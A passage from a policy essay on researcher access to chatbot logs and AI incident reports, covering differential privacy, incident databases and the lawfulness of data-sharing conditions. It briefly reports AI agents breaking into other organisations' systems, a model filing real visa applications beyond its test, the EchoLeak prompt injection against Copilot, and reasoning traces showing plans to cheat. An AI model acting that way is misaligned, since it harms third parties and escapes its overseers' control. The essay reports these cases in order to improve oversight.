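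A rough calculation favours Anthropic for a large service. If a study draws 250,000 conversations at random from 250 million, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected. To get 49 planted conversations into the sample, as in the main experiments, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000. The victim's own conversation would still be missing 999 times out of 1,000, whereas in the experiments it was always included. The attack is therefore a very poor way to expose a particular person when conversations are sampled at random. Sampling would protect users much less if the service were small and the study covered most of its conversations, which could easily happen with a specialised medical chatbot.

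### Adding noise to the numbers

Differential privacy does not depend on guessing what an attacker will do. It adds random noise to published statistics so that no one person's data can change them much. Formally, let *M* be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results *S*,

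P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

A small ε means strong protection. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so adding someone's data can make any result at most 11% more likely. An attacker who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether that person is in the data.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many users received dangerous advice about blood thinners. Each user changes the count by at most one, because the researcher is counting users and not conversations. The standard method adds a random number to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero) with scale 1/ε. The distribution's standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1.

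| ε | One person can make a result at most this much more likely | Standard deviation of the noise | Published figure, 95% of the time, if the truth is 40 | Published figure, 95% of the time, if the truth is 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 14 | 10 to 70 | 3,970 to 4,030 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 2.8 | 34 to 46 | 3,994 to 4,006 |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 1.4 | 37 to 43 | 3,997 to 4,003 |

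At an ε of 0.1, the noise obscures the count for a harm that affected 40 users. If a new model version cut the true number to 20, the noisy count could easily show a rise instead. The same noise barely changes the count for a harm that affected 4,000. This makes it hard to study AI harms, because some of those that matter most, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, may be rare.

A larger ε makes the figures for rare harms usable but weakens the protection. Each additional question also weakens it, because the values of ε add up. Twenty counts at 0.1 each have a combined ε of 2, which means one person's data could make a set of results up to 7.4 times as likely. If the researcher counted conversations, allowing up to 50 from each user, the noise would need to be 50 times as large, with a standard deviation of about 700.

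Plain counts also leave out what people said. Annamalai and colleagues name one system, Urania, that offers a formal privacy guarantee for written insights from chats. They doubt that better filters alone will make the other systems safe.

### Letting researchers read the conversations

Finding out why a chatbot gave bad advice usually requires reading what it wrote. Researchers can do this in a secure environment, and can take away only results that have been checked. But the environment does not make the text anonymous, and a researcher may still recognise a neighbour, so vetting and penalties for misuse matter as much as the technology.

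The results need checking because even a table can expose private information about a person. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system hides the category with only one conversation in it, but anyone can work out that this conversation showed high frustration. Revealing that is fairly harmless, but it would be harmful if the hidden category were "mentions an abortion" and the group came from one small town.

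Users can also donate their own conversations to researchers, the first approach Nicholas proposed in 2024. He wanted AI companies to build in an option to share chats with researchers, and lawmakers to protect researchers who collect chats with the user's consent but not the company's. The Facebook case shows why that protection matters. Donation raises fewer privacy concerns than the alternatives, but people with the interest and technical skill to donate may differ from other users.

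Nicholas's second proposal was for companies to publish statistics on how people use chatbots in sensitive areas such as health care and education. Anthropic's election figures are close to this. Such reports pose little privacy risk, but outsiders can't see how a company reached its numbers, and the company may publish the ones that suit it. The third proposal was to give researchers direct access to logs or have companies run queries for them. Nicholas doubted that technical protections would always be good enough to justify direct access, and recommended pilot programmes, with legal protection for companies that test them.

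Donation would be more useful if companies helped recruit the donors. Moore and colleagues had to take whoever came forward. A company could invite a random sample of its users and tell researchers how many refused and how heavily those people used the product. The donors would still be volunteers, but researchers could measure some of the resulting bias.

### Privacy law

How privacy law applies to shared logs will become a pressing question in the EU in January 2027, when researchers will be able to request data about ChatGPT. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September 2026. (The GDPR is the EU's general privacy law.) The guidelines cover illegal content, advertising, recommendations and the protection of minors, but their table of contents has no section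 on researchers' access under Article 40. OpenAI, the Irish regulator and the applicants will have to work out for themselves much of how the GDPR applies to that access.

The board's draft guidelines on anonymisation may help more. They set three tests, which Anthropic applied in its pilot. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to information about that person elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual. Summaries of large groups can pass these tests, but full conversations almost certainly can't. The GDPR would therefore apply to researchers who read them. The regulation allows research even on health data, if the law provides for it and there are suitable safeguards. Researchers could therefore still use full conversations, but with more paperwork and legal risk.

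Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots bars suppliers from sharing what Utah users type with third parties. It exempts some recipients, such as contractors that help run the chatbot, but not independent researchers. Lawmakers were presumably thinking of advertisers and data brokers, but the law also seems to stop a supplier from giving conversations to a university that wants to know whether the product is safe. Any state that copies the law and later wants to make commercial permission conditional on sharing data with researchers would have to add an exception for them.

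### Chatbots whose operators cannot read the chats

Some services are built to leave no readable log. Proton, a Swiss privacy company, offers a chatbot called Lumo that encrypts saved conversations so only the user can open them. Confer, from Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the messaging app Signal, runs its models inside protected hardware meant to keep even the operator from seeing the prompts.

Keeping no readable logs protects users better than any redaction, but it leaves the company with no conversations to share with researchers. Exempting these services from a data-sharing law would let a company with something to hide adopt the same design to escape the duty. But requiring every chatbot to keep readable logs would take the safest option away from people with the most sensitive questions, such as a worried teenager or an abused spouse.

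Researchers could still ask users of these services to donate conversations. They could also have each user's device add noise to its report of whether a harm occurred, so that no central operator holds the true answers. But if a million devices each added Laplace noise with an ε of 0.1, the total noise would have a standard deviation of about 14,000, which would hide a harm that affected 4,000 people.

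## What would AI incident data tell researchers?

A company that keeps no readable logs may still hear from a customer who was hurt, and a detailed report of the incident can show why the system failed. But reports are a poor guide to how often AI causes harm, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

### What an investigator needs to know

One example is the pharmacy customer who trusted a chatbot's advice about ibuprofen and ended up in hospital. The chatbot had queried a database of drug interactions but seems to have failed to act on the warning. The model may have overlooked it, the pharmacy may have instructed the model to keep answers short and reassuring, or the software around the model may have cut the warning off before the model received it. Each fault needs a different fix, but a news story about the patient would read the same in all three cases.

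*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups, borrowing from the way aviation investigators study human error. System factors come from how a company trained and built the AI. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available to the AI. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act, though the term does not assume that an AI thinks as people do. One incident can involve all three, so an investigator needs several kinds of evidence.

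| What the report should hold | In the pharmacy case | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The model running that day | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
| Settings | Temperature, which controls how much answers vary at random | Whether the fault recurs when someone reruns the conversation |
| Prompts | The customer's question and the pharmacy's standing instructions | Whether the instructions encouraged the answer |
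| Context | Earlier messages and retrieved documents | Whether the customer had mentioned the warfarin |
| Tool calls | The database query, the warning and any error message | Whether the warning reached the model |
| Safeguards active | Whether a filter for medical advice was on | Whether a safeguard failed or was missing |
| Harm done | A bleeding stomach and a stay in hospital | How serious the incident was |

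Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting the first report to a redacted log, the exact version, the settings and a description of the tools, because prompts can contain private details. Companies would keep the complete log and a record of every change to the system for investigators who ask.

Investigators may ask for a conversation after it has been deleted. In 2025, Anthropic kept conversations from business customers for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. If the pharmacy had the same 30-day limit and the patient's son complained after six weeks, the conversation would be gone. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, companies rarely save some of the most useful evidence, such as the exact text that the software assembled for the model. A provider can also update a model without announcing it, and anyone who reruns the conversation will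 then be testing a different system.

The cause of an incident can remain uncertain even when the incident is well publicised. In 2025, security researchers found that an attacker could get Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, to reveal confidential data by emailing hidden instructions to a user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request, or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. They would have needed the logs and the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Written reasoning sometimes includes an open plan to cheat, though it does not always match how a model reached its answer.

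Knowing which safeguards were active can change how researchers interpret an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Those models also ran without their usual safeguards, and were wrongly told in the test instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A reader who did not know about these conditions would probably overestimate how likely the public versions are to do the same.

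Organisations disagree about how much an incident report should include. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three approaches. The European Commission's form identifies the product down to its serial number but has only open questions about the cause, such as "What went wrong with the system?" The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University wants more technical documents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks more about how people were using the system and how independently it acted. The paper also proposes a template in which the reporter marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. This would help companies that have to file within days and don't yet know what happened.

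### What public databases leave out

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit an incident, but most records come from news articles, as do those in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Editors label incidents by industry, type of harm and sometimes probable cause. A developer can check the records for similar failures in similar products. The people behind the AI Incident Database are proud of their work but call it "far from enough".

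News articles seldom contain logs, so incident databases that rely on them can only label causes vaguely. In one example from Ezell and colleagues, a classifier attributed a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in its data. With internal records, an investigator might have learned whether the company's instructions to the people rating the chatbot's answers caused the remarks. Similarly, two injuries caused by self-driving cars can look identical in a database even if one car misjudged a braking car and the other misread a stop sign.

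Many incidents also never reach the news. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The public learned of them in October because Anthropic disclosed them. Harms spread thinly over many people are even harder for journalists to find, because there may be no event to report if, for example, a chatbot makes 10,000 people slightly lonelier.

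### A study of 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used the AI Incident Database to examine whether companies monitor their systems and respond when something goes wrong. Of the 1,365 records it started with, 1,123 were relevant incidents from 2020 to 2026. Excluding deliberate misuse and pure misinformation left 568, and two rounds of manual review left 480. Software then searched each record for words and labels suggesting that the company had met requirements in the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary US framework.

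The search found no evidence of ongoing monitoring in 77.1% of the incidents. It found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9% of those that the AI Act's rule on serious incidents would cover. In 57.5%, somebody recalled, suspended or withdrew the system. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers detected 456 of the incidents (95%), and the organisations using the systems detected 24.

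These figures reflect news coverage at least as much as what companies did. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention the software company's monitoring programme, and if the article leaves it out, a keyword search will find no evidence of it. Mumtaz and colleagues accept that missing evidence does not prove a breach, but they describe the 77.1% as non-compliance. The incidents happened before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were in force, and many took place outside the EU.

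In the study, 87.5% of the incidents that organisations detected themselves counted as wholly or partly compliant with the Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the rest. But the software treated the way an incident came to light as one of its signs of monitoring, so incidents that organisations found themselves were almost bound to score better.

The 95% is also unsurprising for a database that relies on journalists. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors presumably caught most of the others. Software can detect technical failures more easily than harm to a customer, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, companies probably catch many problems that never become public.

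Perez coded incidents more carefully, using two language models from different laboratories to code about 1,400 of them under rules fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, Perez found no sign that anyone had stopped the system. Using two models guards against one model's mistakes, but neither could detect a shutdown missing from the record, so the true share of systems that nobody stopped may be lower.

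### Proposals for an official database

A government could collect incident reports directly instead of waiting for news coverage. In December 2025 The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, called for a national database in the United States that companies would use to report incidents and alert the government to new threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), published in February, draws on closed-door talks in which experts discussed the institutions and infrastructure needed to prevent and prepare for serious incidents, building on the OECD's work on reporting.

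A national database would help researchers only if they were legally allowed to read it. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a reporting hub where companies could report in confidence and only government agencies would see sensitive technical specifications. The public would be guaranteed some access by law, often to less detailed data. Researchers could use the public data to study which industries and harms come up most often, but they would usually need the data reserved for government to find causes. A useful statute would therefore have to give vetted researchers access to both.

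The database's value would also depend on which events developers must report. California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants the laws to specify which data developers must preserve and to require independent investigations of the most serious cases.

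Even then, some incidents would have no company to report them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto experiment in which freely available AI models powered a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. Anyone can run such models on their own computer, where no developer logs their use and no permit is required. They therefore argue for independent reporting as well.

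### Why counts mislead

Suppose two firms report their incidents for a year, and researchers also know how many conversations each firm's chatbot had.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 50 | 200 |
| Conversations | 10 million | 100 million |
| Reported incidents per million | 5 | 2 |
| Share of incidents that the firm reports | 90% | 20% |
| Actual incidents | about 56 | 1,000 |
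| Actual incidents per million | about 5.6 | 10 |

Firm B reports four times as many incidents as firm A, so a newspaper that compared the totals would call B more dangerous. Dividing by the number of conversations makes A look worse. Both comparisons ignore the share of incidents that each firm reports. The actual rate is

*r* = *k* / (*c* × *n*),

where *k* is the number of reported incidents, *c* the share reported and *n* the number of conversations. Once *c* is included, B is again the more dangerous, by nearly two to one.

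A data condition would therefore have to require usage totals, which supply *n*, and give someone a way to estimate *c*. One way to estimate *c* is to sample the logs. If researchers searched a random 5 million of firm B's conversations and found 50 incidents, they would expect about 1,000 in all 100 million, five times as many as B had reported. This works only for incidents that someone can recognise from a conversation. For injuries that happen later, researchers could collect cases from hospitals and check how many appear in the firm's reports.

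A company can leave an incident out of its reports without meaning to hide it. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, and announced three incidents in July 2026. In August, its staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization. Before METR read them, the staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

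Firms can also count incidents and usage differently. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. If a faulty update made the pharmacy's chatbot give the same bad advice to 400 people, the pharmacy could defensibly report one incident or 400. One firm's "conversation" may be a single question, while another's may be an agent working alone for a day. Unless the condition defines both an incident and a conversation, comparisons between firms will mean very little.

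### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

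A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member who sees or makes a mistake can report it to NASA. NASA's analysts may phone for more detail. They then remove anything that identifies the people involved and return the part of the form that carries the sender's name. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not normally fine the sender or suspend their licence. To qualify, the sender must have filed the report within ten days and must not have broken the rules deliberately. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

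NASA publishes many of the anonymised reports in a database that anyone can search. Researchers can use them to learn how crews came to misread an instruction or miss a warning light, which an official record of the flight would not explain. NASA warns researchers not to use the reports to estimate how often anything happens, because filing is voluntary.

The scheme protects individuals, not airlines. Its closest equivalent in AI would protect an engineer who admitted leaving a safety filter switched off. Immunity for the engineer's employer would be riskier, since a company could then avoid a penalty for a foreseeable harm by reporting it. Aviation also doesn't rely on confidential reports alone. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, including the airline's name.

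### Public crash reports for driverless cars

The federal road-safety agency's crash-reporting order for automated vehicles, by contrast, makes reporting compulsory, and the reports are public. Under the version in force from June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes. Anyone can look up which company's car was involved, where and when it crashed, and how badly people were hurt.

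But a company can ask the agency to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These are the most useful items for finding a cause. In 2025, Tesla kept the accounts of its robotaxi crashes confidential, while researchers could read Waymo's. Without the software version, nobody outside the company can tell whether an update made the cars safer.

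The order does not require companies to report mileage either, and the agency warns that the counts are not adjusted for it. Some companies also learn of more crashes than others because their cars transmit data automatically. Waymo's own staff have been able to calculate crash rates. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. Outsiders can check the crashes in that study against the public reports, but they must rely on Waymo for the mileage.

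### Candour against publicity

The argument for confidentiality is that if a company's reports go straight to journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers, its own lawyers will write them and may leave out the admission that would have helped others. Publicity can also hurt companies that look for incidents more than those that don't. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it kept looking, and a company that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report. GovAI recommends testing a "safe harbor", which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly.

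The argument for publishing incident reports is that few people can learn from secret ones. Matias and Zhang observe that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Anthropic described its first three incidents nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Ezell and colleagues add that the regulators who receive confidential reports may lack the expertise to analyse them. If records are public, outsiders can also see when an authority neglects them, which is how researchers caught the FDA's failure to pursue missing trial results. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after an AI escapes its controls.

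The two sides conflict less than they seem to. Candid reporting mostly requires protecting the person who reports and the sensitive details. Other companies and the public can still benefit a good deal from knowing that an incident happened, what kind of system was involved, how serious the incident was and how heavily people use the system. A law could require companies to publish those facts and let vetted researchers read the rest, under the safeguards already available for logs.

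The public part could leave a false impression. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed an internal report that Anthropic had given them on whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

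The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers saw only the report, not the records behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, so the reviewers were not strictly independent. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. The finding is credible partly because it was unwelcome to the company that could have blocked it. Someone who read only the public version would have rated Anthropic's monitoring too highly and had no way of knowing why.

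Redaction does not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no withheld information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. A data condition could give every vetted researcher the same right, with little risk to trade secrets.

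## Could a regulator lawfully impose such a condition and make it stick?

A company that does not want to share its logs or incident reports can challenge the requirement in court, or ignore it and see what the regulator does. No US court appears to have ruled on a law that makes an AI company give logs to researchers, but courts have decided similar disputes about pesticides, cigarettes, raisins, scooters and social media. Under those rulings, a data condition has a fair chance of being upheld if it is attached to a real permit, keeps the data confidential, and asks companies for records instead of opinions.

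### Pesticides and the price of a registration

Before a company can sell a pesticide in the United States, it must register the product with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit health, safety and environmental data. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to disclose most of these data to qualified people who asked for them, and to use them when judging a competitor's application. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data, argued that the government was taking its property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

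The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), agreed that a trade secret can be property. But whether the government had taken it depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and the law had changed twice:

- Until October 1972, the law neither promised secrecy nor provided for disclosure. A company in such a closely regulated industry could not count on secrecy, so disclosure was not a taking.
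- From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect trade secrets. Disclosing them later could be a taking, for which the government would owe compensation.
- From October 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency could disclose its data. It submitted them anyway to get a registration, and this "can hardly be called a taking" if the terms are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

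This is the best precedent for a data condition. Suppose Congress required a permit for advanced AI models, as the MONITOR Act would, and stated from the start that approved researchers could study the logs. Companies would know the terms when they applied, and the government has a legitimate interest in finding out whether chatbots injure people. The same reasoning should apply to a robotaxi permit or one of Utah's exemptions.

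The rule for 1972 to 1978 could make incident data harder to share. California exempts AI incident reports from public-records requests. If it later opened its files to researchers, companies could argue that they had submitted the old reports under a promise of secrecy. The legislature could avoid most of this problem by opening only reports filed after the change.

The 1978 pesticide law also barred the EPA from giving the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent, and usually required it to withhold details of manufacturing processes. An AI law could similarly keep logs from competitors.

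### Is permission to sell a benefit?

Monsanto's case is less helpful for chatbots because companies can already sell most of them without a permit. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies argued that competitors would use the lists to copy their brands, some of which were worth billions of dollars.

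In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld an order blocking the Massachusetts law. The state had relied on Monsanto's case, arguing that a tobacco company that disliked the terms could stop selling there. Judge Torruella replied that permission to sell a legal product is not the kind of benefit a state can trade for a company's secrets. Monsanto had received more in return, including a period in which no competitor could use its data.

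Torruella also weighed what the companies would lose against what the public would gain. The companies might lose their secrets entirely, while the state had to show only that publication "could" help. Torruella pointed out that the companies already gave Texas similar lists without complaint, because Texas kept trade secrets confidential. Judge Selya agreed with the result but considered this weighing unnecessary. Selya thought a state that reveals a secret its owner reasonably expected to keep must pay, even if it has good reasons.

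The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) supports the tobacco companies' side. To keep raisin prices stable, the federal government required growers to hand over part of their crop for free, 47% in one year and 30% in the next. The Horne family refused. The government fined them about $480,000, the value of the raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000.

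The government argued that the Hornes had chosen to sell raisins and could have sold their grapes for wine instead. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because selling produce is an ordinary use of property, and the government cannot make people give up their rights in return for permission to sell it. The Court distinguished Monsanto's case as one about "a permit to sell hazardous chemicals".

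A court would therefore have to decide whether a chatbot is a hazardous product, like a pesticide, or an ordinary one, like raisins. There is a good argument that a model that can break into computer systems is hazardous, but not that a chatbot that corrects spelling is, and companies have sold such chatbots freely for years. The answer could differ between AI systems, so a condition on only the most capable models would be more likely to survive in court than one on every chatbot.

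The raisin case also differs from a data condition because the government took the raisins themselves, while a company that shares a copy of its logs can still use the originals. A trade secret in the logs would lose its value if competitors saw the copy, but it remains a secret if everyone who receives it must keep it confidential. Limiting access to vetted researchers working in a secure environment would therefore put an AI law closer to the Texas rule, which the tobacco companies accepted, than to the Massachusetts one.

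A legislature could strengthen its legal position by offering companies something they have no right to, such as an exemption from a rule or protection from some lawsuits. By this reasoning, Utah's agreements are the easiest to defend legally, and a new licence for chatbots already on sale is the hardest.

The law might survive even if the government lost in court, because a company that wins a takings claim against the government normally gets compensation, not an order blocking the law. The order in the tobacco case stood because Massachusetts had not argued that compensation was the proper remedy. The compensation might be small if only vetted researchers had seen the data.

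### Scooter riders and chatbot users

Users have their own rights, which a company cannot give up in exchange for a permit. In 2018 Los Angeles began requiring electric scooter rental companies to have a permit. The permit required them to send the city the start, end and time of every trip in real time, and the route within 24 hours. Justin Sanchez, who rode the scooters to work and to visit friends, argued that this was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The data did not name riders, but Sanchez said the city could easily identify them by combining it with other records.

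In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that collecting scooter location data was not a search. Under US law, people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily tell a company, and riders knew that the company tracked the scooter in order to charge them. The possibility of identifying a rider later did not change the court's conclusion.

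In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case involving 127 days of phone location data, that people keep a right to privacy in such a detailed record of their movements. The Ninth Circuit said the scooter data differed because it showed separate trips by unnamed people, and because scooters, unlike phones, are not "indispensable to participation in modern society".

Chatbot users also know that they are sending their words to a company, but the rest of this reasoning applies poorly to them. Chatbot logs contain the conversation itself, whereas the older rulings the court relied on concerned dialled phone numbers and bank records. The Supreme Court had stressed that cheques were not "confidential communications". A chatbot account can also hold months of one person's questions, and some people now depend on chatbots for their work.

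A regulator could make the logs more like the scooter data by removing account names and supplying single conversations. But research on delusions needs each user's conversations linked together, and a court would be most likely to protect that linked history, so it is the riskiest data to demand without consent.

ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022) notes that the ruling leaves open whether police need a warrant for a particular customer's location history. A data condition should bar requests about named people and stop police from using the researchers' copy to avoid getting a warrant.

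Even if a court considered collecting logs a search, it could still find the search reasonable. The trial judge in the scooter case thought the city's rule would be reasonable as a safety regulation, and the appeals court did not need to decide the question. California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act is a further obstacle because it restricts how state bodies can make service providers hand over communications. The court held that Sanchez could not sue under that law, but the state's attorney general can. California's legislature would be wise to add an explicit exception for researchers' access.

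Companies can also object to searches of their own records. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show guest registers to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law requiring Airbnb and a competitor to hand over monthly records about their hosts. A data condition should therefore require no more than the research needs, and let a company contest a request before any penalty begins.

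### Records and opinions

The First Amendment limits what a government can make a company say. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, misinformation and four other kinds of content. They also had to explain how they dealt with each kind and report how many posts they had acted on. A company that left out something important could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

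The Ninth Circuit, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), ordered a halt to these parts of the law while the case continued. It reasoned that the reports would force companies to express views on bitterly disputed political questions, so California had to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it did not try to do. The state had called the law only a transparency measure, but the court said this did not matter if the law compelled that kind of speech. Weeks earlier, according to AEI, a US think tank, the same court had blocked a California requirement that online services report on the risk of exposing children to harmful but lawful material.

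The court suggested that California might instead require companies to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining why they had removed them, though it did not decide whether such a law would be constitutional. A requirement to share a sample of chatbot logs would be similar. If the rule also made the company label each conversation as extremism or misinformation, it would resemble the law the court blocked, so the researchers should do that labelling.

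Incident reports need similar care. A regulator can ask the pharmacy for facts such as the date, the model version and the patient's injury, but asking whether its chatbot spread "disinformation" would invite a lawsuit.

A company could still argue that a chatbot's answers are its own speech and that the logs reveal its editorial choices. EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation, told Maryland legislators in March that courts were still working out how far chatbot laws affect speech rights. It thought states were safest regulating outputs that no company would want to claim as its own speech, such as encouragement to commit suicide. Its proposed text for a Maryland bill would require companion chatbot operators to send a state office all complaints about such outputs each year, without personal data, and the office would publish the compiled figures.

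### The first challenge to an AI disclosure law

Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train their systems. Elon Musk's xAI sued just before the law took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

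In March 2026 a federal trial judge refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law while the case continued. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* reports that the judge accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its own too general and abstract. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge treated the required summaries as commercial speech, which a state can regulate more easily than political speech. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to claim that the law destroys secrets.

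This ruling helps a data condition only a little. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the law modest on its face, but logs would reveal far more than a summary. A chatbot company could also point to specific secrets in its logs, such as the hidden instructions it gives the model or the scores that trigger a safety filter. Mondaq objects that the law covers systems released before their developers had any notice of it. A data condition would be easier to defend if it applied only to conversations held after it took effect.

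xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026. That month the Knight Institute (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, described its brief to the court, which argued that transparency laws can weaken technology companies' monopoly on information about their systems. The institute specialises in free speech, so its support for such laws is notable. If xAI wins on the speech claim, a data condition in the western states would be much harder to defend.

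### Trade secrets and proportionality in the EU

EU courts would ask whether a data-sharing condition is proportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business, but a law may limit these rights to serve a legitimate aim. The limit must be able to achieve the aim, go no further than necessary, and impose no greater burden than the aim justifies. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive does not prevent disclosures that EU or national law requires.

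A company that claims secrecy has to justify the claim. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical report on a muscular dystrophy drug, because the manufacturer had not explained specifically how its release would harm the company. In a 2025 case about automated credit checks, the court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. A chatbot company would therefore struggle to refuse access altogether, but it might win redactions or a more secure way of sharing.

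The permit requirement could be harder to defend than the data sharing. The EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 forbids member states to make online services get permission before operating, though it allows permit schemes that are not aimed specifically at online services. In 2023 the Court of Justice also ruled that Austria could not impose general duties on platforms based in other member states. France therefore probably could not require a licence for a chatbot run from Dublin. EU legislators could introduce such a requirement, because they can change the directive.

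### What refusal costs

A lawful condition still has to be worth obeying. In a simple model, a company shares its data if

C < pF + qV,

where C is the cost of sharing, *p* the chance of a fine for refusing, F the size of the fine, *q* the chance of losing permission to operate, and V what that permission is worth. C includes staff and computing, but also the lawsuits and lost customers that might follow if researchers find something bad.

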